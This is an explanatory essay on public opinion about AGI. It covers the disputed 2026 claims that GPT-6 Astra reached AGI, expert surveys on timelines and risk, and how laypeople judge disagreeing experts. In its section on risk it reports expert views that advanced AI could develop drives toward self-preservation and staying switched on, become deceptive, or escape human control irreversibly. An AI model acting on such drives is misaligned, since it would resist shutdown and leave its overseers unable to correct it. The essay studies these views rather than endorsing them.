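# Public opinion on AGI and superintelligence when experts disagree

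## What AGI and superintelligence mean, and whether AGI has arrived

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that people use their minds for, such as translating a letter, recognising a face or writing a program. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some of the world's most valuable companies are trying to build AGI, and researchers disagree about when it will come, how dangerous it would be and what the term means. Most people cannot settle these questions for themselves. They learn about AGI from news reports in which one expert says it has arrived and another says it hasn't, and pollsters then ask them what they expect, how worried they are and whether they want it built.

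Most AI researchers treat AGI and superintelligence as separate milestones, but the public often blurs them, as the journalist Kahn notes in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, similarly complained to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine is conscious. He distinguishes how able a system is from how general it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, systems that learn to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything a user typed, which in his view already made them AGI.

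### Where the term came from

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" for a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College, when the goal was a machine with the full range of human intelligence. Over the next fifty years people applied the label to chess programs, spam filters and shopping-centre voice guides, as the Chinese outlet Huxiu recounts in *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). In a 1997 paper that hardly anyone noticed, Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, wrote of "advanced artificial general intelligence", meaning systems that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed".

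A few years later, the computer scientist Ben Goertzel and several colleagues were preparing a book about machines that could handle many kinds of problem. They wanted a title that would distinguish their aim from the single-task programs of the day. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI". Shane Legg, who did not know of Gubrud's paper, proposed "artificial general intelligence", and the name stuck. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and, according to Kahn, put the phrase on the front page of its first business plan. OpenAI adopted AGI as its mission in 2015. By then, a small research community's term had become a corporate goal, with no agreed standard for when it had been reached.

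### Four definitions in use

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward all help determine which work counts as valuable. OpenAI has also used a looser phrase, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asked in response which humans it meant and what the systems would be smarter at.

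Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI rather than a single threshold. Their 2023 paper *Levels of AGI* rates the breadth of a system's abilities separately from its performance, which it grades on a scale from "emerging" through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A general system at the superhuman level would be a superintelligence. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divided general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition, and proposed testing each one separately on tasks the system has not seen. The results would form a profile of the system's abilities, and to count as AGI it would have to at least match the median adult on each of the ten.

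ARC Prize, a foundation that runs puzzle-like tests of AI, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". A machine that had learned every profession from its training data but picked up new skills slowly could meet the definition in OpenAI's charter but not this one.

The strictest of the four definitions comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, practised forecasters and the public about AI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional who is better than nine in ten colleagues. It must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This standard is much stricter than "most economically valuable work".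 In spring 2026, the Institute's median expert expected AGI in this sense to arrive in 2050, if it arrives this century.

### September 2026: one system, several verdicts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to judge, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch. He said there that AGI had turned out to be "this blurry thing", and that the technology would cross most people's threshold somewhere around Astra, perhaps one model earlier or later.

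Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote without qualification that "AGI has arrived". TNW's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that Nvidia had supplied the chips for Astra's training and had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February. Huang did not define AGI, and Nvidia's financial interest is a reason to want his definition, though it does not make him wrong. On a podcast in March, he had said AGI was already here by the host's own test, which was whether an AI could build a company worth a billion dollars.

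Other specialists were unpersuaded. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Marcus (2026) thought the system impressive and a genuine advance, but expected it to have plenty of trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg, in an interview for *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (2026), that "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin's own trial, a three-hour transfer of music playlists under his supervision, used the older GPT-5.6, so it provides little evidence about Astra.

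Much of the launch publicity was based on ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's newest test. It gives a system small turn-based games without instructions, so the system has to learn by trial and error what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public had played the games beforehand to provide a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, 62.7% and 99.9%.

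The same model earned both scores using different harnesses, the software around a model that governs, among other things, what it can carry over from one step to the next. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every company's model the same bare interface, and the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and to compress long sessions so that earlier work stays usable. The difference is roughly that between a player who must leave the room between turns and rely on a notepad and one who stays at the table. How memory was handled mattered more than the amount of reasoning, since Astra still scored 96.7% through the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none".

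Both scores are accurate. The 62.7% allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The 99.9% is closer to what a customer can get by using the features OpenAI sells. Many reports misleadingly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model scored on the Standard harness, and TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet's own launch coverage did the same. The like-for-like increase, from 7.8% to 62.7%, is still very large. ARC Prize wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games are closed and rule-bound in ways that the world is not. By late November, its results page listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at between 97% and 100%, so the test no longer separated the leading models.

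Set against the four definitions, the evidence on Astra at its release comes out like this:

| Definition | Evidence on GPT-6 Astra | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter: most economically valuable work | Brockman's personal belief; strong results in computer use and science; no published result on GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional tasks | Open |
| Google DeepMind: at least median adult level in all ten faculties | Results on some faculties, no direct tests on others | Not shown |
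| ARC Prize: learns any skill as efficiently as a human | Fewer actions than the median tested player on 96% of levels, with the Provider Adapter | Met inside one kind of game; unknown beyond it |
| Forecasting Research Institute: beats the 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, two tests of practical work | Almost certainly not met |

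EconoTimes (2026), reporting on Astra's two scores, noted that a GDPval result was missing. Outside testing also provides little evidence that Astra meets the economic definition of AGI. TNW reports that the firm Artificial Analysis found Astra better than its predecessor on long pieces of knowledge work but worse on a set of tasks weighted by economic importance.

A week after the launch, AGI Society, a group of AGI researchers, published a more systematic comparison. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) first notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had named a definition, test or threshold. It then compares Astra's results with the tests researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its conversation from a person's. Its central finding is that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. It also warns against crediting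 one system with another's achievements. For example, a stronger internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and Astra formalised and verified it.

Sceptics also have trouble defining AGI. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten tasks and proposed that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. One task is to write an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which few well-educated adults could do. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* accuses such critics of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence, a fair criticism of the screenplay task. Huxiu argues the opposite, that the dispute would have ended if a machine had really reached AGI. That does not follow, because two people can accept every score in the table and still disagree about AGI if one takes it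 to mean doing most paid work and the other all of it.

If AGI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled people across most intellectual work, the September evidence did not establish that it had arrived. Astra was superb on some tests and middling on others, and nobody had measured it across close to the full range of that work. If AGI means a machine that can attempt almost any question, it arrived years ago. The dispute is partly factual, since nobody yet knew how well Astra would cope outside the tests, but much of it is about what AGI means. A newspaper reader has little chance of separating the two from a headline saying that experts disagree.

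### When a contract depended on the word

For several years, the definition of AGI had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, the two companies agreed that Microsoft would commercialise OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies", which left anything more advanced outside the deal. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the wording changed after that. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too loose for a contract, and in 2024 the news site The Information reported that a later agreement instead counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide at that stage whether AGI had been reached.

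In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Both companies therefore had a financial interest in the panel's decision, which the panel would have to make without an accepted test for AGI.

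The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", at the same percentage and up to a total cap. The statement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison read the phrase as the end of the clause, and Brockman supported this reading at the Astra launch. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied, according to Huxiu, that the term was no longer tied to the Microsoft agreement and was now more of a mission-level, even spiritual, concept. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has recently gone further, calling AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

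### How to read the survey evidence

A pollster who asks the public about AGI must choose one of these meanings or let respondents supply their own. That choice affects the answers, as do several more ordinary features of surveys.

Polls differ in how they recruit respondents. In a probability sample, every member of the population has a known chance of selection, for example because the pollster draws home addresses at random. In an opt-in sample, people volunteer, usually by joining an online panel that pays small rewards, and the polling firm then weights their answers to match the country on traits such as age, sex and education. Weighting corrects only the imbalances that the firm has measured. People who fill in online surveys for money may be more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, which would bias a poll about AI.

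The margin of error describes how far a poll result could be off because of random sampling. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a proportion p gives a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With 1,000 respondents and an even split, that is about plus or minus 3 percentage points. For a subgroup of 100 it is about 10 points, and for a change between two polls of 1,000 it is more than 4, so a rise from 50% to 53% may be due to sampling error alone. The formula doesn't account for bad questions or people who refused to answer. Opt-in polls often report a similar figure, which assumes that weighting has made volunteers behave like a random sample.

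Wording effects can be much larger than the margin of error. In an American experiment from around 1940, more people were willing to "not allow" speeches against democracy than to "forbid" them, although the two mean the same thing. Polls about banning or pausing AI could have the same problem. People also tend to agree with statements when asked whether they agree or disagree, and if a question has no "don't know" option, people who had no view until they were asked will answer anyway. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

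In a survey experiment, researchers test whether a message changes opinion by randomly assigning respondents different texts, such as a scientist's warning or a neutral paragraph about something else, and then asking everyone the same questions. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in every other respect, so researchers can attribute differences in their answers to the texts. An opt-in sample is less of a problem here than in a poll that estimates what share of a country holds some view. The setting is unrealistic, though, because respondents usually answer within minutes of reading and hear no opposing argument, and the effect may be gone by the following week.

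Researchers often report such differences as an effect size, d, which is the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. Suppose people rate their worry about AI from 1 to 7 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and those who read a warning average 4.3 against 4.0 for the rest. Then d is 0.2, which is small by the psychologist Jacob Cohen's rule of thumb (0.5 is medium and 0.8 large). If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the warning would be more worried than a randomly chosen non-reader about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. A statistically significant gap is one that chance could not easily have produced, but it can still be small. With 5,000 people in each group, even a d of 0.05 would pass the usual test for significance, though it is less than a tenth of a point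 on that seven-point scale.

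## What AI experts disagree about, and by how much

Experts can disagree about at least four questions: when AGI will arrive, whether present methods can produce it, how dangerous it would be, and how much even very capable AI would change society. An answer to one question settles little about the others. For example, a researcher can expect AGI within five years and think it safe, and an economist can accept every technical prediction and still expect ordinary economic growth.

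### When AGI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and experienced forecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, used the Institute's strict definition of AGI, described earlier. Panellists estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such AGI existed. The median expert put it at 80%. Panellists also estimated the year this would happen, assuming it did. The median year was 2050, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

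These years assume that AGI arrives this century, a condition that headlines tend to omit. An expert who held exactly the median views would put the chance of AGI at 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 20% by 2039. Her estimate would reach 50% only for a date some years after 2050. The range from 2039 to 2065 is best read as a measure of her uncertainty rather than of disagreement among experts.

These answers predate GPT-6 Astra and the other AI results of autumn 2026, and there were signs that they were falling behind even while the survey was open. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete at a given success rate, with length defined as the hours a skilled person would need. The panel's median expert expected the best model at the end of 2026 to manage tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success. On 8 May 2026, METR already reported 3.1 hours for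 a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) found a similar lag when it scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, and the general public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, so the result favours his earlier view, though he rates his own forecasts as too slow as well. These errors are a reason to expect the next answers to be earlier, but they don't show that 2050 is wrong, because the Institute's definition covers every desk job in the economy.

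Older surveys are now more useful for what they show about forecasting than for their dates. In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They asked some when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, and that combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

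The forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations are 69 years apart, though they should be close because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. Similar gaps appeared in 2016 and 2022, and Grace and colleagues do not know what causes them. Respondents asked about occupations had first considered specific jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and tried to name one that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made full automation seem further away. The task questions also told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The answer format also had a large effect. On the task question, researchers who named a year for each probability put even odds 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for each year put them 34 years away.

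Some individual forecasts now look inaccurate. The 2023 respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. About three years later, OpenAI produced a proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

### Disagreement and shared uncertainty

Averaging experts' forecasts can hide how much they disagree, which a newspaper reader would want to know. Suppose each expert on two ten-person panels estimates the probability of AGI by 2040. On panel A, five experts say 90% and five say 10%. On panel B, all ten say 50%. Both panels average 50%, but the experts on panel A are confident and contradict each other, while those on panel B agree that they don't know.

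The difference can be put in numbers. Score the outcome as 1 if AGI arrives by 2040 and 0 if it does not. For a forecast of p, the variance of that score is p(1 − p), so a pooled forecast of 50% has a variance of 0.25. That total is always the sum of two parts:

pooled variance = average of each expert's own p(1 − p) + variance of the forecasts between experts

On panel A, each expert's own variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The forecasts all lie 0.4 away from the average, so disagreement adds 0.4² = 0.16, or 64% of the total variance of 0.25. On panel B, each expert's own variance is 0.25 and disagreement adds nothing.

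The two camps on panel A cannot both be well informed, so it is worth finding out what one knows or assumes that the other does not. The experts on panel B agree with each other, and an eleventh would probably also say 50%. The headline "Experts are split on AGI" would be fair for panel A but misleading for panel B.

The 2047 date comes from averaging the probability curves of 1,714 researchers, so the spread around it reflects both each researcher's own uncertainty and the disagreement among them. When Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much their views on timing differed from the typical AI researcher's, 44% said "not much", 46% said "a moderate amount" and 10% said "a lot".

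### Whether present methods can produce AGI

In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) emailed almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers and analysed the answers of 4,260. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The team did not define AGI, so some of the disagreement was probably about what the term means. A researcher who thought AGI 90% likely this century could also reasonably disagree that it is inevitable, so the 24% do not necessarily all think AGI is impossible.

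Experts are much more sceptical when asked whether current methods can produce AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches (applying the same basic methods with more computing power and data) was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports that 27% of 111 AI experts surveyed agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI, defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

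These results are compatible with the UCL survey, since a researcher can believe both that AGI is inevitable and that it needs an invention nobody has made yet. They all predate the leading models of 2026, and the methods that count as "current approaches" keep changing. Todd attributes recent progress to four things, including reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and giving models more computing time before they answer. One respondent might count those as extensions of current approaches, and another as the new ideas that sceptics had said were missing.

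Field's results also differ by profession. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), AI safety researchers averaged 3.57 for the claim that existing methods can produce AGI, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for people in industry. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so the exact gap means little. It makes sense that safety researchers agreed more, because people have less reason to work on the dangers of AGI if they think nobody knows how to build it.

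### How dangerous it would be

Individual experts' estimates of existential risk from AI span almost the whole range. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, who puts it at effectively zero. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI safety researcher Irving (2026) gives about a 50% chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone. These examples don't show how many experts hold views near either extreme.

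In the 2023 survey, the median respondent gave a 5% or 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, depending on the question's wording. Many respondents were themselves uncertain. About 68% thought superhuman AI was more likely to turn out well than badly, but 48% of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of extremely good outcomes.

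O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of respondents named existential risk, fewer than named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) or jobs (7%). That share depends on how the team sorted the answers, because it counted worries about alignment and control (4%) and about human disempowerment (1%) separately. The three categories together cover at most about 8% of respondents.

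The two surveys don't contradict each other, because the 3% is a share of people and the 5% is a probability of extinction. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% can still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to the forecasting approach. They argue that asking researchers for a probability of extinction treats them as having privileged access to the future, leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk, and hides how diverse and unsure they are. They add that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the 2023 survey, focuses on existential risk. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, had already answered most of this in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Her invitations described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and she paid people to take part so that those worried about AI would not be the only ones to reply. Among respondents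 who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate of the risk was also 5%.

Grace also compares response rates, giving 15% for her survey and 4% for the UCL one. The 4% includes only people whose answers the UCL team analysed, while the team's own figure of 7.6% includes everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace's 15% includes everyone who entered any answer, so it is fairer to compare it with the 7.6%. Neither rate is high enough to rule out bias from who chose to reply.

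Grace gives two reasons for asking researchers to guess at all. People had often claimed that nobody working in AI was worried about extinction, and the survey showed this to be false. Governments also have to bet on the future whether or not anyone estimates the odds. She concedes that the forecasts are unreliable and shift with the wording, and that respondents may be picturing disasters well short of extinction. In one experiment she discusses, people first read about rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then gave their answers as "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were nearly a million times lower than those of people asked in the usual way. Grace replies that this is a single surprising result and that someone who means 0.0001% would type 0 or 1, not 5.

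Grace's argument about bias is more convincing, since a median that stays the same among people who have barely considered the subject is unlikely to come from activists. O'Donovan and colleagues are right that the 5% figure is uncertain. It is good evidence that most AI researchers will not call the risk negligible when asked, but it is poor evidence of how large the risk is.

Experts give higher figures when the question covers more kinds of harm. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI over three rounds in late 2025. This was a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. The highest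 figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design. "Catastrophic" meant harm on the scale of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina passed the financial threshold, so these probabilities are not estimates of extinction.

Field investigated why experts differ and found two clusters of belief. People who see AI as a controllable tool tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always switch them off and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People who see it as an uncontrollable agent expect advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The first group was less familiar with ideas from AI safety research, such as instrumental convergence, the prediction that systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same sub-goals,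 including staying switched on. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their concepts better. But the causation could equally run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject.

The clusters overlap more than you would expect from their names. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Because these add up to 120%, at least about 20% of respondents must have agreed with both.

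Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. Their support for this policy is weak evidence of how likely they think disaster is, because someone who puts the risk at only 2% may still consider that high enough to justify slowing or stopping.

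### How much capable AI would change society

Experts who agree about the technology might still disagree about its consequences. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much of the dispute is about consequences in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists and 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, along with superforecasters and members of the public. They concluded that forecasters disagree more about the economics than about how quickly AI will improve, contrary to the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters mostly agree about the economics.

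Respondents to one survey considered three scenarios for what AI might be able to do by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can handle almost all such jobs that take up to five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Respondents gave each scenario a probability and forecast the American economy overall and under each scenario. Economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability on average. Their median forecast for annual economic growth in the late 2020s was 2.5% overall and 3.3% under the rapid scenario.

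The variance decomposition extends the calculations in panels A and B. It uses the pooled distribution produced by repeatedly drawing a scenario at random, then a forecaster, then an outcome from that forecaster's range of possibilities. The variance of this distribution has four sources. Two are individual forecasters' uncertainty about which scenario will occur and about what would happen in each. The other two are disagreements between forecasters on those same questions. The table gives each source's share of the variance for economic growth and for labour force participation, the proportion of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

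| Source of variance | Economists: growth, 2030 | Economists: participation, 2050 | AI experts: participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals unsure about effects | 78.7% | 56.7% | 34.0% |
| Individuals unsure about AI progress | 4.9% | 3.5% | 3.6% |
| Disagreement about effects | 16.1% | 39.7% | 61.7% |
| Disagreement about AI progress | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% |

The economists' forecasts of growth in 2030 resemble panel B, with more than four-fifths of the variance coming from each economist's own uncertainty. The AI experts' forecasts of how many Americans will be working in 2050 look much more like panel A. In all three columns, disagreement about the effects of AI is far greater than disagreement about AI progress.

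That last comparison probably exaggerates the contrast with Cunningham. The calculation merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so if one economist expects slow progress and another moderate, their disagreement about AI progress is counted as one about its effects. There could be many such disagreements, since the middle half of economists gave the slow scenario anywhere from about a 17% to a 60% chance. The calculation also picks up disagreement about AI progress only if progress makes a large difference to the outcome, and these economists expected even rapid progress to add less than a percentage point to growth by 2030. Karger and colleagues give an example in which two invented forecasters expect growth of 8% and 6% under rapid progress and about 2% otherwise, and 89% of the variance comes from which scenario occurs. They also acknowledge that respondents may have understood "rapid"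 differently. Only about 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average.

The economists' written reasons still support the main finding. Many pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which took decades to show up in productivity. The same idea is central to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean minor. They reject the idea that AI is something like a separate species, whether it would save us or destroy us.

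Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they launched a research organisation to pursue it. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than its abilities will. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years, so the useful question is how to make trials faster without making them unsafe.

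Researchers who expect superintelligence soon see such bottlenecks as temporary. If AI can automate AI research, each generation of systems helps to build a better one, and a system far more capable than people might find its own way around slow institutions. Kapoor and colleagues observe that company leaders who promise a century of progress in a few years share this premise with some of the industry's fiercest critics, who want to slow the technology down because of it. The two groups agree almost entirely about how powerful the technology would be, but disagree about whether the outcome would be good.

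One central disagreement is whether AI can do open-ended research, where answers can't be checked automatically. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests with better models, which might settle this part of the dispute. Todd's finding that forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was doesn't settle it, because both sides expect rapid improvement but disagree about what will follow.

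Most experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel lean towards AI bringing a very large but familiar kind of change. On average, they gave a 35% chance that AI's impact by 2040 would be that of a "technology of the century", comparable to electricity, a 24% chance that it would be that of a "technology of the millennium", comparable to agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be on the scale of the rise of humans. Among experts who had also answered in 2025, the share who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

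### The certainty trough, and whose views reach the public

While studying the accuracy of nuclear missiles, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie noticed that officials who relied on the missiles, but had not built them, were much more confident in them than the engineers who worked on the guidance systems. The engineers knew how much judgement went into the tests. Outsiders who distrusted the whole programme were also more doubtful than the officials. Uncertainty was therefore high among the people closest to the technology, lower among those further away, and higher again among those furthest from it. MacKenzie called the dip in the middle the "certainty trough".

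O'Donovan and colleagues apply the idea to AI and conclude that the researchers closest to the technology are more uncertain than people further from it. Their survey fits this conclusion only loosely. It found a wide range of opinions, but people who disagree with each other can each be confident in their own view. The survey also did not measure how certain a comparable group one step further from the technology was.

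It is also unclear who counts as close. More than three-quarters of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations, but a few companies build the most advanced models, so a professor of machine learning may be a step removed. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial stake, which would include the heads of those companies. Yet in Todd's scoring the company leaders came closest to being right, at least over 18 months. Their inside knowledge and their interest in selling the product push their forecasts in the same direction, and 18 months is too short to tell the two influences apart.

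The public hears from a small and unusual selection of experts. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced his resignation in a series of posts. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), the thread soon dominated headlines and cable news, and one of the posts had 24.1 million views. Other researchers at leading laboratories then issued their own warnings. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

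The certainty trough does not describe these people well either. Coxon wrote "could", Christiano spoke of a risk, and Irving gave 50%, the most uncertain forecast possible. They differ from most of their colleagues in how high they put the danger. Irving's figure is five to ten times the medians in the 2023 survey. The quarter of UCL respondents who neither agreed nor disagreed that AGI is inevitable gave reporters little to quote.

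## How people interpret disputes between experts

Someone who hears one AI researcher put the risk of catastrophe at 99% and another put it at zero cannot check either figure. They might believe whichever expert sounds more convincing, settle on something in between, or decide that neither expert knows. Philosophers have asked which of these responses is reasonable. Psychologists have studied how people explain such disputes and how hearing about them affects trust and opinion. Most of this research is on other topics, such as vaccines and climate change, so applying its results to AGI takes care.

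### Choosing between two experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person could tell a real doctor from an impostor. John Hardwig argued in the 1980s that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, was less pessimistic, arguing that a novice usually lacks an expert's reasons but may have her own reasons to think one expert knows more than another. He suggested five sources for such reasons: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, credentials, interests and track records.

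Experts' arguments give a novice only limited help in deciding whom to believe. Most of an expert's premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't check them, and a rival expert will often deny them. A novice can still watch how a debate goes. If Anna rebuts each of Ben's points and he never rebuts hers, that is some evidence that she knows the subject better. Quick and fluent answers are weaker evidence, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can give them without knowing much. Few people see two AI experts argue at length, and even then the experts may not address each other's claims. Jensen Huang gave no definition of AGI when he announced that it had arrived, so it is hard to say what would have counted as a rebuttal.

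Counting how many experts hold each view helps only if the experts are at least partly independent of each other. Suppose a novice has no idea whether present methods can produce AGI, and a researcher, X, says they cannot. X had a 60% chance of saying this if it is true and a 30% chance if it is false. X's opinion therefore doubles the odds that X is right from 1:1 to 2:1, which raises the probability from 50% to 67%. If an equally reliable researcher, Y, reaches the same conclusion independently, the odds double again to 4:1, or 80%. But if Y believes whatever X believes, Y would have agreed whether X was right or wrong, so the odds stay at 2:1, no matter how many others follow X in the same way.

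In general, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by this ratio:

P(Y agrees with X, if X is right) ÷ P(Y agrees with X, if X is wrong)

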